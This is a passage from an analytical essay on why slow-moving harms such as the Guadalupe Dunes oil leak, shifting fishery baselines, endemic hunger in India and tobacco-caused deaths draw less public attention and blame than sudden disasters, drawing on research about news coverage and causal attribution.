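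The value of the gas had changed. By the end of 2017 the operator had paid about €1.2 billion in compensation, and strengthening 22,000 buildings was expected to cost about €10 billion more. Alexander Verdoes and Boin, who wrote the chapter on Groningen, blame the long delay on the country's dependence on the gas and on the company and the ministry actively suppressing the problem. The timing supports their point about dependence. But residents had campaigned for years, and courts had limited production and made the company liable for more kinds of harm, so dependence fell partly because people were already resisting.

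The editors call the book a "proof of concept", and they recruited students to write many of the case studies. They also chose threats that already seemed to fit the definition. The cases can therefore suggest why governments neglect some slow threats, but they offer no comparison with slow threats that governments handled well.

### The leak at Guadalupe Dunes

An oil company leaked petroleum into sand dunes on the California coast for 38 years before anyone reported it. The sociologist Thomas Beamish reconstructed how that happened from interviews, company memos and court records. In *Silent Spill* (2002), he argues that many serious pollution problems go unacknowledged because they cause no dramatic destruction or disruption.

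The Guadalupe oil field lies about 170 miles north of Los Angeles. Union Oil, later called Unocal, acquired it in 1951, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal goes to extremes to remediate two California petroleum spills*. The crude oil there was too thick to pump easily. During the 1950s, the company switched for economic reasons from using steam to injecting diluent, a clear petroleum thinner similar to diesel, according to NOAA's *Guadalupe Beach; Guadalupe, California*. The diluent pipes corroded and leaked a little at a time. The diluent sank through the sand and settled on top of the groundwater, where it was mostly invisible except in wet seasons, and some of it reached the beach and the ocean.

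Nobody knows how much escaped. Beamish estimates up to 20 million gallons. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guadalupe Oil Field* estimates 12 million, in at least 80 separate plumes. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that experts hired by Unocal estimated that 4.6 million to 8.5 million gallons were in the ground, not counting what had reached the ocean. The leak was slightly larger than the Exxon Valdez spill by the state's estimate, but smaller by the company's.

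Many people knew something was wrong. Oil workers saw the leaks, regulators visited the field, and beachgoers could smell petroleum. The Los Angeles Times (1993) dated the discovery of the first leaks to 1978, twelve years before the public heard about them.

For a long time the workers saw little to report, because each leak was small and the sight and smell of petroleum are normal in an oil field. By the time they understood how much had built up, reporting it would have put the operation they worked for at risk. Beamish (2000), in *Accumulating trouble*, calls the collective secrecy that followed a "culture of silence". The people who knew most about the leak had the strongest reasons to say nothing, yet the law relied on Unocal to report its own spills, and the field was closed to the public. Turner's idea of incubation explains the early years well but the later ones less well, because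 by then the workers had recognized the danger and were hiding it.

A whistleblower finally reported the leak in February 1990. Unocal had stopped injecting diluent by the end of that year. It also built an underground wall at the beach and began pumping the liquid out. According to the journalist Paddock, state investigators later traced more than 591,000 gallons to pipeline breaks between 1986 and 1990 that the company had failed to report. In March 1994 Unocal pleaded no contest to three criminal charges and was ordered to pay $1.5 million, the Los Angeles Times reported.

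Even after the whistleblower came forward, the leak took years to become a public issue. The main local newspaper ran 162 stories about it between 1990 and mid-1997, and more than 80% of them appeared after 1993, once government agencies had intervened and the size of the leak was becoming clear. The cleanup has also been slow, and the state still lists it as in progress. Crews could work on the beach only in winter, to protect the plover, a shorebird, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Oil Spill Cleanup Advances*.

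### The same coast, with faster spills

Sudden oil spills nearby became news much sooner. In the year the whistleblower came forward, the tanker American Trader spilled crude oil off Huntington Beach, about 200 miles down the coast.

| | Guadalupe Dunes | American Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Diluent, which is clear | Crude oil, which is dark and sticky |
| Amount | 4.6 million to 20 million gallons | 399,000 gallons |
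| Pace | Small leaks over 38 years | A single accident |
| Where it went | Mostly underground, in a closed oil field | Onto a public shoreline |
| Who knew first | Workers and the company, years before the public | The public and officials, at about the same time |

The tanker accident meets Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event, and the leak does not. But the substances also differ, so the contrast may owe as much to the look of crude oil as to the speed of the spill. There was a similar contrast in 1992, when one of Unocal's pipes burst in the same county as the Guadalupe field and put 6,000 gallons of crude oil into the sea and onto a popular beach. The spill was about one two-thousandth of the state's estimate for Guadalupe, but it killed 62 seabirds and 20,000 young salmon, closed the beach for a long time and made front-page news. Both cases involved the same company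 and county, so neither can explain the difference in attention. The gap was even wider in the national press, where newspapers ran 504 stories about the Exxon Valdez and nine about Guadalupe between 1990 and 1996.

The sudden spills also helped people notice the slow leak. Beamish (2001), in *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal*, found that local newspapers reported each new accident alongside a list of Unocal's earlier ones, so readers came to see Guadalupe as the latest and largest in a series. One activist called it "the straw that broke the camel's back". Residents were angry mainly because they believed the company had lied and the state had let it. Few said the leak had seriously harmed their health. Groningen's residents lost trust in much the same way, and Boin and colleagues regard this loss of faith in public institutions as perhaps the most worrying effect of creeping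 crises.

The Guadalupe leak is only a partial model for a threat like antimicrobial resistance. Concealment prolonged the leak, and one whistleblower could end the concealment. A whistleblower has no such secret to reveal about antimicrobial resistance, because the WHO has been warning about it publicly since 1998.

### Two weaknesses in the concept

A creeping crisis is easiest to identify once it has erupted. Boin and colleagues admit that some creeping crises go away on their own and that only a few cause real damage. If the harmless ones look the same as the others at first, nobody can be sure that an incident is a precursor event until the larger event arrives. The researchers have applied the label to climate change and antimicrobial resistance in advance, but doing so depends on forecasts, and the forecasts for deaths from resistance have already changed a great deal. This uncertainty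 also makes official caution more defensible than the word "insufficiently" in their definition suggests. They warn that a government can quickly lose public trust if it takes drastic measures before the impact of a threat is clear.

The definition also counts a slow threat as a creeping crisis only when the authorities have done too little about it, which makes the claim that governments neglect creeping crises true by definition. It does not specify how much action would be enough. It excludes threats that governments handled well from the start, although comparing them with the neglected ones would be the best way to find out what made the difference. Avian influenza, for example, might not qualify, because American officials prepared for it while cases were still few. The 2020 paper calls for research on "successful instances of creeping crisis management", but few such cases would meet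 its own definition.

Birkland avoided similar circular reasoning by calling events "potential" focusing events until their effects were known. Researchers could likewise choose slow threats by their pace and precursor events, and treat the government's response as the outcome to explain.

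## Noticing gradual harm

Whole populations can get used to a harm, much as the oil workers at Guadalupe got used to the sight and smell of petroleum. A harm's salience, or how strongly it stands out to people, depends partly on how bad conditions are and partly on the baseline, which is what people treat as normal. If the baseline keeps moving towards present conditions, a harm can get worse without becoming more salient.

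### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem in a 1995 article, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal, so each generation saw only its own part of the decline.

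Something similar happens among fishermen. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* compared older and younger fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast. Of the older fishermen who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore), 73% recognized that one shark species had been overfished. Beginners thought it was naturally rare there. Young spearfishermen did not mention several snappers and groupers that older fishermen listed as depleted. The fishermen had gradually switched to other species, including some they once used only as bait, so newcomers had little reason to ask what was missing. Older fishermen may exaggerate how good the fishing used to be, but the gap between the age groups is what we would expect if Pauly is right.

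A baseline can also move within one person's lifetime. People may behave somewhat like the frog in the popular story that sits in slowly heating water until it boils, although real frogs try to get out when the water becomes too warm.

### A model of a moving baseline

A small model can show how a steady decline might never alarm anyone. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a condition, such as the pollution in a lake, worsens by an amount *b* every year. Each year, people's baseline, the level they treat as normal, also moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the level they see. If the gap between the two levels is *g* this year, it will be (1 − *a*)*g* + *b* next year. The gap grows at first because the baseline lags behind, but as the gap widens, the baseline moves more each year. The gap levels off at *b*/*a*, where the yearly catch-up, *ag*, equals the yearly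 worsening, *b*.

With *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, it settles at 5:

| Year | Total worsening | Baseline | Perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 45.0 | 5.0 |

If people become alarmed when the perceived gap reaches 10, this steady decline never alarms them, even after 50 years. A single jump of 12 in a previously stable lake alarms them at once, although that lake ends up far cleaner than the one that declined for 50 years.

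A jump of 6 would not set off the alarm in a stable lake, but added to the settled gap of 5 it brings the total to 11, which does. A fairly small incident can therefore alarm people if a slow decline has already brought them close to their limit.

The alarm fades, however. A year after the jump of 12, the gap has fallen to 9.6. A year after the jump of 6, it has fallen to 9.8, even though the lake is still getting worse. People have started to get used to it. This is another reason, besides boredom and competition from other news, why a policy window might close before anyone has fixed the problem.

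In the model, alarm depends on the speed of the decline, not the total damage. With these settings, a lake that worsens by 2 a year or less never sets off the alarm, while one that worsens by 3 a year sets it off in the fifth year. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' point about slow dangers that suddenly speed up. Records also matter in the model, because people who kept comparing the lake with its original state would see a gap of 10 in the tenth year, even at the slow rate.

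The model assumes that people react only to change, but some harms hurt however familiar they are. It also covers only one condition at a time, and a loss might be even harder to notice when prosperity is rising.

### Getting used to unusual weather

Weather is one of the few subjects on which researchers have measured how fast a baseline moves. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified posts about weather by keyword and compared the number in each county each week with that week's temperature, the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990 and its temperatures over the previous 15 years. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s,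 the researchers could compare people who faced equally unusual temperatures but had had different amounts of time to get used to them.

People posted more about temperatures unusual for the place and time of year, but the effect wore off. In the coldest conditions, a week 3°C colder than in the 1980s drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years in a row of such cold. Unusual heat in humid weather stopped attracting comment even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years back.

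This is close to the moving baseline in the model, which is also a weighted average of past conditions. When a condition worsens steadily, the perceived gap equals the yearly change multiplied by the average age of the memories in the baseline. With *a* = 0.2, that average age is five years. Under the estimate by Moore and colleagues, the average age must be between two and eight years, so even after a century of steady warming, people would perceive no more than eight years' worth.

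They applied their estimate to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100, assuming high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming was very large compared with the 1981–2010 average but only slightly above zero compared with the moving baseline, and in 26% of years the weather would seem cooler than expected.

The researchers also tested whether people had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted and no longer suffered from them. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years, long after people had stopped commenting on the heat or cold, so the temperatures were apparently still making people unhappier.

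The finding for heat is weaker than the one for cold because it depends on leaving out drier places. When the researchers included them, the effect shrank and became less certain. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may be slower to get used to storms, fires and floods. People who are silent on Twitter may still be concerned about climate change, since they also learn about it from scientists and the news. The researchers found that belief in climate change was higher in counties that were warm compared with the moving baseline, but they present this as an initial result.

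### Turning a trend into a yes or no

Lake Carnegie, in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze often enough for people to skate and play hockey on it. As an undergraduate at Princeton University, Grace Liu searched local newspaper archives and found that skating there had declined sharply over the past century. Residents felt this as a loss. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, explains that this led them to ask whether people notice climate change more easily when the data are presented as a yes or a no.

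Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated both sets of data so that the trends were equally strong. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town.

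*Graphs that make the frog jump*, SciComm Bites' summary of the research, reports an average rating of 7.5 among people who saw the lake graph and 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph. With real data from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Liu and colleagues put the overall difference at 0.40 standard deviations, a modest effect that they found repeatedly. People who saw only the lake graph even perceived a larger rise in temperature than people who saw the temperatures themselves.

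The researchers' explanation is that yes-or-no data make a slow decline look like a sudden shift. In a further experiment with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought the pattern changed at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on when the change happened. In both groups, people who saw a change rated the impact of climate change higher.

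The lake graph may also have moved people because it represented the end of a pleasant tradition, and the researchers accept that emotion could play a part. A bigger limitation is that participants saw eighty years of data at once, so their baseline had no time to shift. The experiments therefore test how well different records display a gradual change more than how people notice one as they live through it. Even the temperature graph was rated 6.6 out of 10, which suggests that a long record makes a slow trend fairly visible in either form.

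### Slow disasters on the evening news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shooting. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims received no relief from the United States government. A similar storm had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

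Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for this pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The U.S. networks' evening news covered about a tenth of them, and the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about a fifth. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. They therefore identified periods when disasters had to compete for airtime, using the Olympic Games and the time each broadcast gave to its top three stories, neither of which is related to how severe a foreign disaster is.

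Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. To have the same chance of relief as on an ordinary day, a disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths. Coverage made little difference to the worst disasters, which would have received relief anyway, or to the smallest, which would not have received it even with coverage. On average, coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 points. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, it raised the chance by around 70 points, though the margin of error is wide. The estimate changed little when the researchers left out the third of each year's observations with the busiest news, when big stories were most likely to distract officials directly.

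They also estimated how many deaths each kind of disaster needs to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person, allowing for the country, the date and the number of people affected:

| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
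| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The paper's introduction gives a rounded figure of 40,000 for droughts, but in the detailed results the figure is 38,920 and applies to food shortages. It is also very imprecise. The data include only 38 food shortages, of which the networks covered about one. In the researchers' model, a tenfold rise in deaths adds only about ten percentage points to the chance of coverage, so a small error in the estimated gap between two kinds of disaster greatly changes the resulting number of deaths. Shifting the estimate for food shortages by one standard error would multiply or divide the 38,920 by about five.

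The method probably also exaggerates how much the networks neglected slow disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg counted a disaster as covered only if a story appeared between two days before its recorded date and 40 days after, so a famine that became news three months after it began would count as ignored. Speed also cannot fully explain the differences in coverage, because storms and floods are sudden too but are far less likely to be covered than volcanoes, which are also rare and spectacular. Andrew Natsios, an American aid official whom the paper quotes, said that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on".

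Still, the size of the harm doesn't easily explain the ranking. The networks covered 4% of droughts, though droughts killed far more people per disaster than any other type in the data.

### Famine and everyday hunger in India

A famine is sudden compared with endemic hunger, the undernourishment that continues year after year in a poor population. In *Hunger and Public Action*, the economists Drèze and Sen (1989) argued that democratic India had been good at preventing famine but bad at dealing with endemic hunger, partly because famine is more newsworthy.

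India's last great famine under British rule, in Bengal in 1943, killed about 3 million people. The government had famine relief rules dating from the 1880s but deliberately chose not to apply them. After independence in 1947, India had several alarming falls in food production but no famine on that scale. The relief system still relied largely on offering people paid work, usually for cash, so that they could buy food, with direct help for those unable to work. According to Drèze and Sen, the change was political. Newspapers reported the first signs of starvation and opposition parties attacked the government over them, so waiting was too politically risky for any government.

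China had no such pressure during the famine of 1958–61, which killed between 16.5 million and 29.5 million people. Local officials exaggerated the harvests and were afraid to report their problems. National leaders believed they had 100 million tons more grain than they did, and China went on exporting grain while people starved.

India did worse than China on endemic hunger. In the mid-1980s India's death rate was 12 per thousand, compared with 7 in China. Applied to India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. About every eight years, more people died in India because of its higher normal death rate than had died in the whole Chinese famine. Yet Drèze and Sen found that Indian journalists and politicians had mostly failed to make endemic hunger a major political issue. One possible reason, under the model, is that when a condition is bad but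 no longer getting worse, the baseline eventually catches up with it and the perceived gap falls to zero.

The figure of 3.9 million covers more than hunger, since China also had over twice as many doctors for its population and spread them more evenly. Famine is also easier to deal with because emergency work and food can end it, whereas endemic hunger may require land reform, schools and lasting health services. Indian governments might have neglected endemic hunger because of the cost even if newspapers had reported it every day.

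The main criticism is of the other half of the contrast, which Sen later strengthened into the claim that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, replies that the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar caused a famine as Sen himself describes one, a sudden collapse in how much people eat. One survey found that average intake there fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. Registered deaths in 1967 were 34% above the 1968 level. India had a free press and elections throughout. Drèze was also cautious about India's record, and wrote in *Famine Prevention in India* that what sustains people in a crisis does "little more than keep them barely alive". Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, reported that drought had again reduced families in two Indian states to eating bark and grass,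 while the government held more than 50 million tons of surplus grain.

Democracy is also not the only protection against famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) points out that Kenya, which had not been a democracy, was the only African country to have avoided famine entirely since independence. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s but still suffered a severe famine in the south, which had little representation in parliament and whose people the press largely ignored. Like the early coverage of AIDS, this suggests that a sudden harm may not stand out if the people who decide what is news care little about its victims.

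These cases refute the idea that a free press is enough to prevent famine. They are much weaker evidence against the contrast between how the press covers famine and how it covers endemic hunger. In Bihar the press turned the crisis into a national political drama, though it often reported the causes badly. It gave far less coverage to the ordinary hunger that much of India lived with.

### Noticing a harm without acting on it

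Salience cannot fully explain why endemic hunger persists, because the people who go hungry already know about it but lack the power to make others respond. Myhrvold-Hanssen contrasts India as a whole with Kerala, a poor Indian state with the same freedom of the press. In 1981, women's life expectancy was 67.6 years in Kerala and 52.1 in the country as a whole. He credits land reform and education, and suggests that widespread literacy helped people make demands on the state. A government can also act on a harm that is not in the news. China reduced endemic hunger without a free press, which Drèze and Sen attribute partly to its leaders' ideological commitment.

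People may also notice a change without recognizing its cause. Liu told Grist, an environmental news site, that Princeton residents had "definitely noticed" that they could get out onto the lake less often. But they did not necessarily connect this with climate change. Someone who misses skating but blames a run of mild winters has no reason to demand action.

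## Attributable cause

People usually make political demands about a harm they have noticed only once they trace it to an attributable cause, because they have nobody to complain to if they think it was bad luck. An attributable cause is an identifiable actor, product or decision that could have been different.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation once took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, use these workers to show how an injury turns into a dispute. The first step is naming, in which workers come to see their breathlessness as a disease, asbestosis. The second is blaming, in which they hold their employer or the manufacturer responsible. The third is claiming, in which they take the complaint to that company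 and ask for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the company refuses it, or delays so long that the workers take the delay as a refusal.

Blaming requires more than knowing what caused an injury. The injured person must believe that somebody broke a norm and that something could be done about it, however unlikely a remedy is. Felstiner and colleagues don't count grumbling about the weather or inflation as a grievance, because it blames no one in particular.

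Most injuries never lead to a claim. People fail to see that they have been harmed, or see it and blame nobody, or complain only to friends. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that poorer and less educated people drop out earlier. If so, cheaper courts would mainly help those who had already recognized an injury and blamed someone for it. They offer this as a framework for research and admit that naming, or recognizing an injury, is hard to study, because asking workers about their symptoms may change what the workers notice. They were also writing about individuals and the law, whereas a political demand requires many people to blame the same party at roughly the same time.

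### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone explained how people come to agree on whom to blame in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). Stone argued that bad conditions do not become political problems by themselves. Political actors compete to explain them, and each explanation puts the responsibility somewhere different. Stone sorted the explanations by whether someone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result:

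| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | Intentional cause: assault, oppression, a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent cause: side effects, carelessness, neglect |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: a machine, or people acting like one, carries out someone else's will | Accidental cause: earthquakes, storms, machines that run amok |

An accidental cause leaves nobody to blame, so people who want a government to act try to move the problem into one of the other three categories. They might argue that a company was negligent, which makes the cause inadvertent, or that it knew what would happen and went ahead, which makes it intentional. The accused company argues for a less blameworthy cause. If it can't pass the harm off as an accident, it will usually say that it could not have known.

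During the 1960s, Americans began to blame car manufacturers for road deaths, which they had mostly put down to chance or bad driving. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers had chosen designs that made crashes more likely and more deadly. General Motors then hired private detectives to investigate Nader and had to apologize before a Senate committee, which made the company easier to blame. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, although no single crash had prompted it.

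Stone noted that statistics help advocates argue that a harm was intentional. Once a manufacturer can estimate how many drivers will die in a car, continuing to sell it unchanged looks like a decision to accept those deaths, even though nobody can predict which drivers will die.

The prevailing explanation does not determine the policy. *Measles, Media and Memory* applied Stone's types of causal explanation to decades of coverage in two American newspapers. Soon after the vaccine arrived, journalists wrote about measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they attributed the disease to inadvertence by parents who did not understand the vaccine's value and officials who did not realize that budget cuts would spread the disease. Finally they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated intentional explanations with conservatives,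 yet during the same period the federal government became more involved in providing vaccines, which is usually a liberal policy.

### The problem of many hands

Stone's categories are easiest to apply when one person or company caused the harm. In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome. He called this "the problem of many hands."

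When many people share the blame for a disaster, a prosecution can fail. In March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to another post, and the captain, who had no indicator light on the bridge, assumed they were shut. An official inquiry found fault at every level of the company. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because English law required at least one senior person to be individually guilty, and the carelessness was spread over too many people. Parliament changed the law in 2007.

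The ferry's owner was at least easy to identify, but no single party is responsible for antimicrobial resistance, which results from millions of prescriptions and farming decisions, most of them individually defensible. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were a much simpler target because they were a single family of products from a few manufacturers. Stone thought explanations involving whole systems were of little use in politics because they identify nobody who could take responsibility and no obvious place to start.

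Politicians often replace such explanations with simpler ones. *Causal narratives in public health* found that English policy on long-term illness describes a single chain from a person's behaviour to risk to disease. The paper argues that what causes a disease and what would prevent it are separate questions. Even if overeating causes a person's diabetes, telling people to eat less may not prevent the disease.

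### Whom television viewers held responsible

News coverage also affects whether people blame individuals or governments. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar ran experiments on this in the 1980s, using two kinds of television report. An episodic report covers a particular person or event. A thematic report gives background and tends to use statistics (Springer and Harwood, 2023).

In *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (Iyengar, 1989), residents of Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. The study separated two easily confused questions: who caused a problem and who ought to relieve it.

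The poverty experiments gave the clearest result. Viewers who saw poverty presented as a national condition tended to hold society responsible, while those who saw a particular poor person more often held that person responsible. In a 1986 national survey, the amount of public assistance people thought a poor family should get varied with how the interviewer described the family. *Is Anyone Responsible?*, a *Commonweal* review of Iyengar's book of the same name, notes that episodic coverage of poverty also reduced support for government programmes and raised approval of leaders who wanted to cut them.

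Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television, because it mostly uses episodic reports, leads viewers to blame private individuals and makes elected officials less accountable. *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017), by the advocacy research group FrameWorks Institute, illustrates the difference with two texts about health care. The episodic one, a newspaper article, follows a 22-year-old in New Jersey who went without insurance until his wife found a state programme that would cover the family. The thematic one, an account of a report on New Hampshire's health system, describes falling coverage and rising costs across the state. A reader of the first could easily conclude that the problem was a lack of information, and that the family had solved it.

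These findings complicate the case for focusing events. Film of a single victim or wreck draws attention, but it may also lead people to blame someone other than the government. Rock Hudson's illness made AIDS front-page news without showing why the CDC's prevention plan had made no progress.

It is unclear how far Iyengar's results apply outside the experiments. Viewers answered questions soon after a single viewing, whereas most people's views on poverty form over years. The frame also made little difference to views on unemployment, which viewers blamed on society whichever kind of report they saw. Kim, Carvalho and Davis (2010) found that American news coverage of poverty mostly pointed to social causes and solutions, with television only slightly less likely to do so than newspapers. An episodic report need not imply that its subject is to blame, since a story about one family can still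 mention that the local factory closed.

### Tobacco and the long argument over cause

Tobacco is the hardest case to explain if mobilization needs a disaster. The Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed about 20 million Americans between 1964 and 2014, but no single day stood out. Lung cancer typically appears decades after a person starts smoking, and many smokers never get it, so people could not see the connection just by watching the smokers they knew.

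Epidemiologists found the link between smoking and lung cancer by comparing groups of people. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study of patients in London hospitals. Of 649 men with lung cancer, two had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a similar pattern in the United States the same year. Patients might misremember how much they had smoked, so Doll and Hill then asked British doctors about their smoking and tracked their deaths. The death rate from lung cancer rose steadily with the amount a doctor smoked.

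The tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers. It denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised that the industry would pay for research. The companies' research committee then spent decades drawing attention to other possible causes, such as air pollution and heredity. In Stone's terms, the industry was turning a simple cause back into a complicated one. It only needed people to believe that scientists were still arguing, not that cigarettes were safe. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contained the sentence "Doubt is our product."

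In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report by ten experts who had reviewed thousands of articles. The government had let the tobacco industry veto candidates for the panel, which made its findings harder to dismiss. The report concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and that the average smoker's risk was nine or ten times a non-smoker's.

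Most of the public accepted this fairly quickly. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. But the government's response was mild. A 1965 law put a warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous" and stopped states from requiring stronger ones. Cigarette advertising disappeared from television and radio in 1971.

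### From the smoker to the company

By the late 1960s most Americans recognized that cigarettes were harmful, but they still largely blamed smokers for the harm. The warning label helped the cigarette companies in court because they could tell juries that smokers had known the risk. The companies also kept telling the public that the risk was unproven, and for a long time both arguments worked. Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families filed 813 claims against the industry. Only two won at trial, and higher courts overturned both verdicts. In one of those cases, over the death of Rose Cipollone, the jury had found her 80% at fault because she smoked.

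Two developments weakened the argument that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke could cause lung cancer in non-smokers, who had made no such choice. Then, in 1994, newspapers and researchers obtained thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents, which a former law firm employee had copied. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. A few weeks before the documents became public, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

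Because of the documents, the tobacco companies could no longer say they had not known about the harm, so their role changed from inadvertent to intentional cause. The documents also cast doubt on how freely addicted smokers chose to smoke.

That May, Mississippi sued the industry for what the state had spent treating sick smokers. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was useless against a state government, which had made no such choice. Other states followed. In November 1998 the four largest companies reached a settlement with 46 states. The other four states had settled earlier. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, close their research council and make millions of pages of documents public.

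### What attribution achieved

Scientists had strong evidence against cigarettes 14 years before the federal government endorsed it, and 48 years before the companies agreed to pay the states. Over the same period and since, smoking has fallen a long way. The CDC's national survey gives these figures for adults:

| Year | Adults who smoked cigarettes | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | First full year after the Surgeon General's report |
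| 1980 | 33.2% | Nine years after the broadcast advertising ban |
| 1990 | 25.5% | Smoking ends on almost all domestic flights |
| 1998 | 24.1% | Settlement with the states |
| 2010 | 19.3% | |
| 2024 | 9.9% | |

More than half of the decline in smoking since 1965 came before the 1998 settlement. Smoking fell by about 0.55 percentage points a year both from 1965 to 1998 and from 1998 to 2024. As a share of the remaining smokers, however, the annual decline rose from about 1.7% to 3.4%, so it is unclear from these figures whether blaming the companies made people quit faster. The settlement raised cigarette prices, which reduces smoking, but higher taxes also raised prices, and bans on smoking in workplaces and bars spread in the same years. The states spent only a small part of the settlement money on prevention.

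Britain had no equivalent settlement, but smoking declined there much as it did in America, from about 45% of adults in 1974 to about 12% in 2023. Tying the harm to a product probably mattered most for smoking rates, because it gave individuals a reason to quit and governments something to tax and restrict. Blaming the companies brought compensation, exposed the deception and made politicians less willing to work with the industry.

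The industry's delay still shortened many lives, though nobody can say how many of the 20 million would have lived longer if smoking had begun to decline a decade earlier. An industry can also delay action without disputing the cause. *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?* points out that lobbyists can keep an event from leading to change by spreading disinformation about how much a remedy would cost or how acceptable it would be.

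### Clear culprits and little response

Harm from alcohol can be traced to a product as easily as harm from tobacco. The CDC attributes about 178,000 American deaths a year in 2020–21 to excessive drinking. Yet Congress has not raised the general tax rates on alcohol since 1991, and inflation has cut their value by more than half. Most drinkers come to no great harm, so they tend to blame the minority who drink too much, and alcohol makers encourage this by advising customers to "drink responsibly". Many smokers also escaped disease, but doctors regard no level of smoking as safe, and smoke harms bystanders more directly than drinking does.

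A school shooting has an even clearer culprit, whom the police usually identify within hours. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Congress passed a modest gun law in 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Deep conflict over guns explains much of the inaction, but having an obvious killer may also make it easier to treat each shooting as one person's crime, just as Iyengar's viewers blamed the poor person they had seen.

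### Responses to harms with no culprit

Governments regularly respond to earthquakes, even though nobody causes them. On March 10, 1933, an earthquake at Long Beach, California, killed about 120 people and wrecked dozens of schools, a few hours after most pupils had gone home. Within a month the state had passed the Field Act, which set strict standards for building public schools. It acted partly because people blamed officials for having allowed many badly built brick schools. In Stone's terms, the earthquake was still seen as an accident, but the collapse of the schools came to be seen as neglect.

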